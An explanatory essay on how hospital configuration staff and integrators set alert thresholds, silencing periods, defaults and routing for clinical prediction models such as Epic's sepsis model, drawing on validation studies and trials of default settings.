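# Integrators and configuration staff in AI oversight: what they decide and how often deployments fail there

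## Who adapts AI systems to an institution, and what they set

Configuration staff are the analysts, informaticians and IT workers who fit a purchased software system to the institution that employs them. Integrators do similar work from outside, as consultants or vendor employees, installing the system and connecting it to the institution's data and routines. Both groups mostly change settings, rules and lists rather than the vendor's code. Their work matters for AI safety because many AI systems rely on a person to review their output, and the settings determine which cases reach that person, in what form and how late.

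Most of the evidence comes from hospitals because researchers have studied their software for two decades. Hospitals use an electronic health record (EHR) to keep patient records, place orders and show warnings. Any EHR function that advises clinicians counts as clinical decision support (CDS), from a simple drug-allergy rule to a machine-learning score that predicts which patients will get worse. A few vendors, including Epic and Oracle, dominate the American hospital EHR market.

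### From the vendor to the bedside

The vendor supplies the software, often the model, and usually some suggested starting values. Vendors vary in how much they leave for the institution to set, and Epic leaves a great deal. *The Tension between National and Local Concerns* reports an interview in which a director preparing for Epic's introduction in Central Norway said, "You are actually building this system yourself."

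During a large installation, integrators and the institution's own staff work together. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is replacing about 130 local versions of its in-house record system with a single one from Oracle Cerner. Brunner, Cannedy and colleagues (2023), in *Software is Policy*, interviewed 29 members of the councils that decided, with consultants and Cerner representatives, what the new system would contain. The councils made clinical decisions that look like IT work, such as which antibiotic doses would be ready to order for a urinary tract infection and which staff could prescribe.

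Once the system is live, the hospital's own staff take over most of the adjustments. The application analyst does most of the hands-on work, building and maintaining rules inside the record system. A clinical informatician, often a nurse or doctor by training, works out with ward staff what a rule should do. A physician builder is a practising, vendor-certified clinician who builds part-time. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Physician Builder Policy* (2025) sets an expected minimum of two to four days of building a month, depending on the level of access. The chief medical information officer is the executive above them and, according to *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist*, often reports to the chief medical officer, the chief information officer or both.

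*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) describes who approves and builds alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinical leads review requests from their own hospital, specialty governance committees decide whether a new alert should exist, and an information systems team for the whole hospital group creates and maintains it. The end users are the nurses and doctors who see the alert on their screens.

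An EHR exists in several copies so that staff can test a change before it affects patients. In the process described in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Physician Builder Playbook* (2024), the builder first makes the change in a development copy that holds only invented patients. An analyst moves it to the test copy, where the builder tries it again. The analyst then files a change request, and a Change Advisory Board, which meets twice a week, must approve it before the change enters production, the live copy that clinicians use. Many hospitals also run a new alert in silent mode for a period, which means it runs on live data but clinicians do not see it.

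### The settings behind one alert

A hospital still has much to set after it buys a model, as Stanford Hospital's alert for patients at risk of sudden decline shows. Epic supplies the model, a logistic regression that uses 31 measurements to score every inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes what the hospital did with it.

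The Stanford team first tested the score on its own patients. Epic had measured how well the score predicted a decline at any time after the prediction, but Stanford wanted warnings 6 to 18 hours ahead because a shorter lead leaves clinicians too little time to do anything useful. Of 6,232 hospital stays, 152 involved an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. The team then set the system to alert at scores above 65. At that threshold, the sensitivity (the share of true cases that the system flags) was 0.20, and so was the positive predictive value, or PPV (the share of flagged cases that are true). If both rates count hospital stays, the system would have flagged about 152 stays, about 30 of them correctly, and given no useful alert for about 122 patients who deteriorated.

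The score ranked patients only moderately well (an area under the curve of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the team hid it from clinicians and instead told them that flagged patients had a 1 in 5 chance of needing urgent help. Clinicians in the design sessions favoured an icon in the patient list, a banner in the chart, and an interruptive alert on the phone (a pop-up that the user must answer before continuing).

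The table below fills gaps in the Stanford case with examples from elsewhere, because published accounts seldom cover all the settings of one alert. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found that studies often leave out the threshold, the update interval and the user interface. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied the Stanford alert in use. *P-WIN deployment* covers a model running in silent mode for a children's intensive care unit. Its developers chose the threshold to reach 80% sensitivity on past data. The remaining examples come from an alert that Basit, Baldwin and colleagues (2018) built for emergency nurses at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, described in *Agile Acceptance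 Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*. The alert appears when a nurse is about to give medicine by mouth to a patient with a suspected stroke who has not had a swallowing test. It is a plain rule with no AI, but it has the same kinds of settings, including a default, which is the value or choice that applies unless the user changes it.

| Setting | Example | What can go wrong |
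|---|---|---|
| Patients included | Stanford excludes patients who receive comfort care only | The rule leaves out a group that needed the alert, and nobody notices its absence |
| Threshold | Stanford alerts at 65 out of 100 | Too high, and sick patients go unflagged; too low, and false alarms swamp staff |
| Refresh interval | Every 15 minutes at Stanford, every 30 for P-WIN | The score lags behind a patient who is declining fast |
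| Silence after an alert | 12 hours for P-WIN; 24 hours at UT Southwestern once a nurse records that oral medicine is allowed | Too short, and repeats pile up; too long, and a second decline passes without warning |
| Recipient | Stanford planned to alert physicians first and add nurses later | The alert reaches someone who is away from the patient or cannot act |
| Pop-up or passive display | Icon, banner and phone alert at Stanford | Staff overlook the icon, or dismiss pop-ups out of habit |
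| Preselected orders or answers | UT Southwestern preselects neither "passed" nor "failed" for the swallowing test | Users accept a default that is wrong for the patient |
| Ways to dismiss | UT Southwestern offers a list of reasons, which can start the period of silence | One hasty click turns the alert off for a day |
| Logging | Stanford's database mixes silent test alerts with real ones | Nobody can establish later who saw which alert |

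Almost none of these settings change the model. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* notes that its policy for silencing repeat alerts "changes no prediction", so a drop in alerts does not show that the model has improved. A hospital that buys a well-tested model can still get bad alerts if these settings are poor.

### Whether configuration is part of oversight

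Reviewers can check only the cases the system is set to show them. A Stanford doctor who judges every alert perfectly still gets no alert about patients whose scores stay below 65. On this argument, whoever sets the threshold at 65 does part of the overseeing before any patient arrives, and a hospital that examines only how doctors respond to alerts is looking at the smaller part of the oversight.

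The argument draws on an older idea from accident research. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient. Latent conditions arise from the decisions of "designers, builders, procedure writers, and top level management", which can create lasting weaknesses such as "untrustworthy alarms and indicators". A latent condition can lie dormant for years until it combines with someone's slip, but staff can also find and repair it before anyone is harmed, which is rarely possible with a slip. Reason added that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken. The Stanford team, for example, had reasons for its threshold, but the threshold still leaves a large gap.

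The public administration paper *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the Dutch student grants office as it automated. Officials there once judged each applicant in person; one department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and later a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into decision trees. They had to decide what vague terms meant, and a court rejected their interpretation on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks these people and could not name an existing body that did.

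How far this carries over to hospitals is uncertain. Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to agencies that process thousands of cases under legal rules, and left open whether it applies to nursing. A follow-up, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), reports that the computer decides about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year, while fraud-risk rules select the rest for an official. No official looks at that 90%, but a hospital nurse still sees the patient whose score stayed low, and may notice the decline without an alert. So the oversight argument is strongest where a case reaches a human only through an alert, and weaker on a well-staffed ward. The paper also reports a contrary finding by Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded in 2007 that front-line staff in automated agencies keep their discretion and that the technology merely conceals it.

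A more direct objection, which has decent support, is that configuration staff carry out what vendors and committees have already decided. *Representative Participation in a Large-Scale Health IT Project* describes a Norwegian project in which the vendor typically gave groups of clinicians their configuration tasks week by week. Brunner and colleagues found that VA council members expected authority to pass from local informaticians to national bodies. At Vanderbilt, physician builders cannot move their own work into production, and any work involving CDS must start with a specialist analyst's evaluation. Vendors may also suggest thresholds. Epic recommended 25 out of 100 for a first evaluation of its updated sepsis model, though *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that each health system sets its own.

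But staff still have to turn a committee's approval into specific settings, and part of what was intended can get lost. The emergency nurses in Dallas asked for a warning before any oral medicine. The first version of the rule checked a field that covered only scheduled doses, so it missed the medicines their department often ordered "as needed". Basit and colleagues don't mention any decision to leave those out. *Healthcare AI Infrastructure*, a model developer's account, describes a similar gap at the University of Michigan, where a deterioration model ran inside Epic's software. Hospital analysts controlled much of how the model ran, but the developers seldom spoke to them, and communication tended to become "a big game of telephone". Some changes also bypass the committees. Vanderbilt University Medical Center exempts certain work within a builder's own clinical area from institutional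 governance, including department preference lists and new patient scores, although an analyst still reviews it. After launch, it may also be unclear who is in charge. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports this problem with the clinical ownership of alert upkeep.

The objection is probably right that vendors and committees, rather than analysts, have authority over the large choices, at least in well-organised hospitals. That does not contradict the claim that settings determine what a reviewer sees, but if vendors and committees make the choices that matter, better training for analysts will not help much.

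### A test for attributing failures

Every alert depends on some setting, so showing that a setting played a part in a failure proves little. Attributing the failure to configuration, rather than to the model, the vendor's code or the user, should require a yes to each of these questions.

1. Could the institution or its integrator have changed the thing that failed, through settings, rules, lists or data connections? If only the vendor could, the fault lies in the product.
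2. Did the software carry out the configuration as staff had entered it? If not, the fault lies in the vendor's code.
3. With the same model, code and users, would another value available at the time have prevented the failure without causing comparable failures elsewhere? If no value would have, the model is too weak for the job.
4. Did the user respond reasonably to what the system showed? If not, the user shares the fault, or bears it alone where the settings were sound.

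If the records are not enough to answer a question, the cause is undetermined. Who chose the value is worth recording separately from the cause, because an untouched vendor default, a committee's decision and an analyst's typing error need different fixes.

Three faults in the Dallas alert show how the test applies. Staff had specified that the alert stay silent for 24 hours after certain answers, but someone entered 2. This was a build error, because the design was correct but was entered incorrectly. The design also left out as-needed medicines, and staff entered it as written, which was a conceptualization error. Both errors belong to configuration. The designers had also wanted the alert to link to the swallowing-test form, but the software did not support such a link when a nurse scans a medicine. That fails question 1, so it was a limit of the product. The team caught all three faults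 before any nurse saw the alert, so they show that such faults arise but are not evidence of harm.

At Stanford, by contrast, most of the failure to catch patients was due to the model, or to the decision to use it for warnings so far ahead. A lower threshold would have caught more of the missed patients, but four in five flags were already false, and lowering it would probably have raised that share.

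Configuration errors can look like model errors. At Michigan, hospital analysts built the report that fed patient data to the model, column by column. A wrong column would be a configuration failure, because it would make a sound model give a wrong score. Failures after local retraining are harder to classify. Every site in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tuned Epic's model on its own past patients before using it, so it is no longer clear what counts as "the same model" across hospitals, and poor performance at one of them may come from both the original model and the local tuning.

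Question 3 is the hardest to answer from ordinary records. The best evidence is a comparison in which only the setting changes, such as running one model on the same patients at two thresholds. Answering question 4 requires a log of what each user saw, which even a well-resourced hospital may lack. At Stanford, for example, Gallo and colleagues could not reliably separate silent test alerts from those clinicians received.

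## Validation studies: what the choice of threshold does

Validation studies can help answer question 3, whether another setting would have prevented a failure. Researchers run a model on patients whose outcomes they can look up, keep the scores, and count how many true cases an alert would have caught at each threshold. Judging the results requires some idea of what a good threshold would be.

### A rule for the threshold

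Suppose a model gives a patient the probability *p* of having some condition. If the system stays silent, the expected loss is *p* times the loss from a miss. If it alerts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm. An alert is worth sending when the second figure is smaller than the first:

$$(1-p)\,L_{false} < p\,L_{miss} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L_{false}}{L_{false}+L_{miss}}$$

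$L_{false}$ is the extra harm from alerting on a patient who does not have the condition, compared with staying silent. $L_{miss}$ is the extra harm from staying silent about a patient who does, compared with alerting. The threshold should depend only on their ratio. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Conversely, whoever sets a threshold of *t* is treating a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody discussed the comparison.

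Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, use ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as an example. They estimate that 95 in 100 women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, against 15 in 100 with a detected one, so missing a cancer harms 80 more women in every 100. Unneeded surgery on a benign tumour causes serious complications in 5 of 100. The threshold is then 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, and at that level the model caught 98% of the cancers in their data and cleared 61% of the benign tumours. A threshold of 31% produced the fewest total errors, but that total counts a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation, and the model caught only 88% of the cancers at that threshold.

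Doctors do not agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm either. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds between 5% and 40% for the same decision about ovarian surgery. A threshold of 5% implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while 40% implies that it is 1.5 times as bad.

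The rule needs a calibrated model, meaning that about 20% of patients given a probability of 20% turn out to have the condition. If the model is poorly calibrated, the threshold from the formula corresponds to a different actual risk than intended. The rule also assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm, which is often untrue when staff are scarce. Wynants and colleagues point out that where specialist care has a long waiting list, a false positive does more harm because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. So two hospitals with the same model and similar patients can have good reason to choose different thresholds.

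### One model at three thresholds

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), data scientists show the clinical team what would happen at several thresholds, and the team picks one. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the table the team would see, covering 930 cases over 10 months, of which 205 are true cases. The last column below is an addition to the paper's table, calculated by applying the rule backwards.

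| Threshold | How the data scientists found it | Alerts | True cases caught | Misses | PPV | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.182 | Aim for one true case in three alerts | 520 | 162 | 43 | 0.31 | 4.5 times |
| 0.192 | Maximise the Youden index | 494 | 154 | 51 | 0.31 | 4.2 times |
| 0.586 | Aim for one true case in two alerts | 72 | 39 | 166 | 0.54 | 0.7 times |

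Raising the threshold from 0.192 to 0.586 more than triples the misses without any change to the model. Using 0.192 implies that a miss is about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm, while using 0.586 implies that a miss is less bad than a false alarm.

A shortage of staff may explain that second judgement, which otherwise looks hard to defend. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts death and recommends a palliative care consultation. If every alert goes straight to a few specialists, they may be able to answer the 7 alerts a month that a threshold of 0.586 produces but not the 49 that 0.192 produces. If the patient's own team screens the alerts first, false alarms take none of the specialists' time and the lower threshold makes more sense. The right threshold therefore depends on who receives the alerts, because that determines how much harm a false alarm does, and staff who settle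 the two separately can easily get one wrong.

The figure of 4.2 follows from maximising the Youden index, and nobody at SickKids would have chosen it directly. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged. Van Calster and colleagues object that maximising it implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, regardless of the harms. The SickKids numbers fit that objection fairly well, since the prevalence was 22% and the threshold was 0.192. If the condition had been half as common, the same method would probably have given a much lower threshold and implied that a miss was far worse, even with the patients' interests unchanged.

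A clinical team can avoid the formula by comparing the extra true cases with the extra false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.586 to 0.192 catches 115 more true cases and adds 307 false alarms, or 2.7 for each extra case. The team then has to decide whether catching one more case is worth 2.7 more false alarms, which does not depend on calibration. The table also allows a rough check of calibration. Every case flagged at 0.586 had a predicted risk of at least 58.6%, so if the model were well calibrated, at least that share should have been true cases, but only 54% were. With 72 alerts, the gap could easily be chance, but the ratio of 0.7 is still only approximate.

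Once the team has chosen, SickKids runs the model in silent mode for a trial period whose length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. The clinical team then decides whether the model performs well enough to go live. Yan and colleagues describe a sensible way to choose, but they give no results from these trials to show how the choices worked out.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reports on an alert used at Intermountain Medical Center in Utah. Severe sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Clinicians asked for a model that would catch 80% of cases with fewer than 15 false alerts a day. After staff reviewed its performance on past cases, the hospital set the threshold at 0.05. Over the next 15 months, the emergency department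 had 93,773 visits, including 352 with severe sepsis. The alert caught 76.4% of those 352, with a median of 9.6 false alerts a day.

A threshold of 0.026 would have caught 85.2% with 15 false alerts a day. That is roughly 31 more patients and 2,400 more false alerts, or nearly 80 false alerts for each extra patient. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden a false alert is. Here it was a page and an email to the charge nurse, so the lower threshold looks attractive, but the clinicians' own limit would have ruled out a much lower one.

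The Intermountain team also delayed the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival, because clinicians were reluctant to accept alerts that came without a raised white blood cell count. Accuracy barely changed, but clinicians trusted the alert substantially more. A validation study that measured only accuracy would have shown no benefit from the delay.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied hospital model also predicts sepsis. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had told customers to expect at least 0.76.

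According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model at a threshold of 6 missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all patients. Epic replied that Michigan had set the threshold low, which would be likely to produce more false positives. That may explain the false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more patients with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two Houston emergency departments that also alerted at 6, because Epic recommended it. Across 145,885 visits, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis in the next six hours and a positive predictive value of 7.6%.

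The main problem here was the model, not the choice of threshold. Alerts sent at random to 18% of Michigan's patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, and the model caught 33%. When a model separates patients this poorly, lowering the threshold mostly reduces misses by adding a large number of false alarms. The model also performed poorly at other hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results for version 1 from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72.

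Version 1 also showed that a threshold can become outdated even if nobody changes it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Within three weeks of the first case, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but staff still had to respond to them.

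### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022, Epic replaced the model with version 2, which uses a different method (an ensemble of decision trees) and which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in February 2026 and covers 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) in four health systems. Version 2 generated the live alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

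Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold that would have caught 60% of sepsis cases at each. The last column of the table below is an estimate from the published sensitivity, PPV and share of patients with sepsis.

| Site | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | PPV at that score | Encounters flagged per 1,000 |
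|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.13 | about 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.26 | about 150 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.25 | about 80 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.20 | about 50 |

If all four had used 25, the threshold that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because it had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch 60%. Emory and MetroHealth would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than at their thresholds of 37 and 35. Oregon would have seen smaller increases in both. A manager comparing the four alerts might have concluded that Michigan's staff had configured theirs badly, even though all four used the same threshold.

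Because each site had fine-tuned its own version of the model, the spread from 14 to 37 does not show how much the sites would have differed with an identical model. The practical lesson for configuration staff is much the same, because fine-tuning can change the scale on which they set the threshold. A threshold recommended for the original model, or borrowed from another hospital, may no longer suit their own version.

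Mass General Brigham's test avoids this problem because all its hospitals used one locally trained version. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 encounters and looked for the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. Across all patients the threshold was 9, which caught 82% of cases, had a PPV of 11% and flagged 21% of encounters. Among patients admitted through the emergency department it was 18, which caught 69%, had a PPV of about 20% and flagged 36%. Sepsis was more than three times as common in the emergency group (10% against 2.9%) and, as at SickKids, prevalence influenced the threshold because the method ignored harms.

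A different Epic model, which predicts death within a year, shows a similar pattern. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that both used a threshold of 45. The model flagged 63% of those who died among Stanford patients with metastatic cancer, but only 23% among adults aged 65 and over in the south-eastern United States. Their other example of differences between sites is weaker, because both studies took place at the University of Michigan. Those studies tested the first sepsis model at the same threshold and found a PPV of 12% and 8%.

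Dutta and colleagues also warn that the sepsis score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Before an analyst can set the alert to appear above a 10% risk, someone has to find out which score corresponds to that risk at that hospital. Even then, the model's usefulness depends on what the alert triggers. Weighing true alerts against false ones, Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm, and the PPV never passed 50% at any score. These results could support an alert that asks a nurse to take another look, but they are a poor basis for one that starts antibiotics automatically.

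The measured performance of a threshold also depends on the definition of sepsis. The PPV of 11% at Mass General Brigham is based on Sepsis-3, the definition the hospital had used to train the model. In the same analysis, the PPV was about 7% under a common definition used for federal quality reporting and about 6% under another used for public health surveillance.

The 60% figure in the four-system study also depends on an exclusion rule that is less visible than the threshold. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. The share of sepsis cases removed ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the share caught falls from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Many of them had just arrived and probably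 already had a doctor or nurse at the bedside, so the lost warnings may have mattered less than you would expect from these percentages. But a hospital that expects its alert to catch 60% of all sepsis would be wrong because of this exclusion, not because of the threshold.

### Repeat alerts and periods of silence

Because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays above the threshold can trigger dozens of alerts. The workload depends on the rule for repeat alerts as well as on the threshold. In Michigan's test of version 1, clinicians who received one alert per patient would have had to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation. The figure rose to 109 if they re-evaluated patients each time the score passed the threshold and looked for sepsis in the next four hours.

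Version 2 has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, there were 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one if sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, and 4 to 8 if it could follow at any time in the stay. Alerts were most frequent just after admission. In a simulation, silencing further alerts on a patient for eight hours substantially reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

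Silencing can also hide important alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, examines this at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The researchers applied Epic's suggested threshold of 25 to scores from 31,951 hospital stays during which version 2 ran in silent mode, without local fine-tuning. They evaluated the same scores in two ways.

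The patient-level method, which most clinical studies use, counts each stay once. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. With this method, the AUROC was 0.86, the sensitivity was 62% and the PPV was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one.

The prediction-level method is closer to what staff experience. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The patient-level figures were higher partly because that method uses the time sepsis began, which nobody knows at the bedside. It also doesn't count false alerts from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis.

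When the researchers added eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts caused the drop. Suppose a patient triggers an alert two hours after admission and develops sepsis eight and a half hours later. The alert counts as false because it came too early, and it silences the system until half an hour before the sepsis begins. The eight-hour rule, which staff may have added to spare nurses repeated alerts, then removes nearly all the useful warning time.

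This result probably overstates the harm from silencing alerts. The analysis does not count any benefit from an early alert that led a nurse to watch the patient more closely. Other hospitals also got much better prediction-level results before any silencing. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, and the four-system study found 0.81 to 0.85 over 12 hours at three of its sites and 0.75 at Michigan. Those hospitals, unlike Tufts, had trained the model locally. The Tufts researchers also averaged separate results for each hour after admission, which may be a harder test than pooling all hours. Silencing can plausibly mask later warnings, but a drop to near chance at one hospital group that had not trained the model locally is not a good guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

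A hospital can test this before going live with little extra work, because it already has the scores from silent mode. It can replay them with silences of two, four and eight hours and count how many patients would have had no alert in the hours before they deteriorated. Counting total alerts would miss the problem, because a longer silence always reduces the total, which looks like an improvement.

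### From a setting's effects to its causes

Validation studies are most reliable for showing whether another threshold would have caught more cases and how many false alarms it would have raised. They are somewhat less reliable once an alert is live. The Sepsis-3 definition requires that a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, so if an alert prompts those orders, they can help make it count as correct. In the four-system study this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not rise after the switch and the hospitals had already been using version 1. Even in silent mode, the definition also misses the patients who most needed an alert, those whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated.

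These studies also contain little information about the people who configure the alerts. The researchers chose the 60% benchmark themselves, and it may not match the threshold at any of the four systems. At Tufts and Mass General Brigham, no clinician saw the scores. Ostermayer and colleagues report that the live threshold in Houston was the one Epic recommended, but not who accepted it or whether anyone considered another. Intermountain's clinicians put their targets on record, but the other studies give no way to trace a threshold to whoever approved it.

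That limits how much validation studies can tell us about how often configuration causes failures. The SickKids example shows that one setting can more than triple the number of missed cases, but calculating a failure rate requires knowing which thresholds hospitals use, and only surveys can establish how many hospitals test them locally. These studies also don't establish whether patients fared better. The four-system study was not designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, and a lower threshold that catches more cases in a validation study doesn't help patients if staff ignore the extra alerts. Measuring the effect on patients takes a trial or a before-and-after study in which a hospital changes the setting and tracks outcomes.

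## Trials and before-and-after studies of defaults and alert routing

A hospital can find out what a setting does by changing it without changing the software. The best studies keep the old setting at some sites, so that researchers can separate the new setting's effect from that of other changes at the time. Studies most often test default quantities for opioid painkillers, partly because American hospitals have wanted to prescribe fewer of them.

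### Default quantities and preselected orders

The prescription form for a common opioid at Montefiore Medical Center in New York typically opened with the quantity set to 30 tablets or left blank. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) changed the default to 10 tablets at a randomly chosen half of the centre's 36 primary care and emergency sites, and compared new prescriptions for 21,331 patients. Prescribers could still enter any number.

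At the changed sites, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, probably because doctors in general were becoming more cautious with opioids. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, the researchers attributed 7.6 percentage points to the default. In a before-and-after study of the changed sites alone, the estimated effect would have been 15.8 points, about twice as large. Several of the studies below have no comparison group, so their estimates may be too large for the same reason.

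The effect on the total amount prescribed is less certain because it depends on the statistical model. The adjusted estimate is 2.1 fewer tablets per prescription, but the raw average fell by 6.9 tablets at the changed sites and by 10.4 at the other sites, which had started higher.

The lower default may also have done some harm. Across all patients, Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant rise in repeat prescriptions or emergency visits. But in an exploratory analysis of schedule II opioids, a more tightly controlled class that includes oxycodone, the change raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points and emergency visits by 1.7 points, relative to its effect on patients who received other opioids. Some of those patients may have run out of tablets while still in pain. This is relevant to question 3 of the test for attributing failures (whether a different value would have caused comparable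 failures elsewhere).

Other defaults have changed prescribing much more. In November 2022, the University of Pennsylvania's health system set the default supply of statins, which lower cholesterol, to 90 days. Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025) report in *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* that the share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The increase was 20.3 percentage points relative to levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose default stayed the same. Hispanic patients were less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get a 90-day supply, but the default narrowed the gap from 19.9 points to 6.9.

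Doctors at one hospital were supposed to check a patient's platelet count after a platelet transfusion, but the order form left the test optional, and they ordered it for 7% of patients. When the hospital preselected the test, the figure rose to 59.4%, and when it removed the preselection, the figure fell to 7.5%. This reversal makes a background trend an unlikely explanation. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) describes this case in a review of hospital studies. All nine changes to defaults covered by the review had the intended effect.

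A perfect record is a little suspicious, since hospitals have less reason to publish a default that did nothing. Raban and colleagues also rated none of the studies of defaults as having a low risk of bias. Still, the platelet result would be hard to explain any other way, and the two controlled studies found effects in the same direction. The finding that defaults change what clinicians order is about as well established as anything in this field. It is much less clear whether patients end up healthier, because most of these studies counted orders.

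### Why defaults change what clinicians do

The simplest explanation for why defaults work is that changing one takes a few keystrokes and accepting it takes none. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, staff removed starch, a fluid given by drip, from one prescribing template. Doctors could still prescribe it elsewhere in the system, but average use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013, *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*). The doctors had already meant to use less starch, so the template may have been the obstacle.

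But effort can't fully explain the effect of defaults. When the Yale New Haven Health System lowered its opioid default from 30 pills to 12, the median prescription after ten common operations fell from 30 pills to 20 (Psychiatric News, 2018). Many surgeons must have typed in their own number, and they still prescribed less than before. A default can act as a starting point that people adjust from, or as a hint about what the hospital considers normal, and these data can't separate the two. They also cover only three months on each side of the change and include no comparison group, so part of the fall may have been a general trend.

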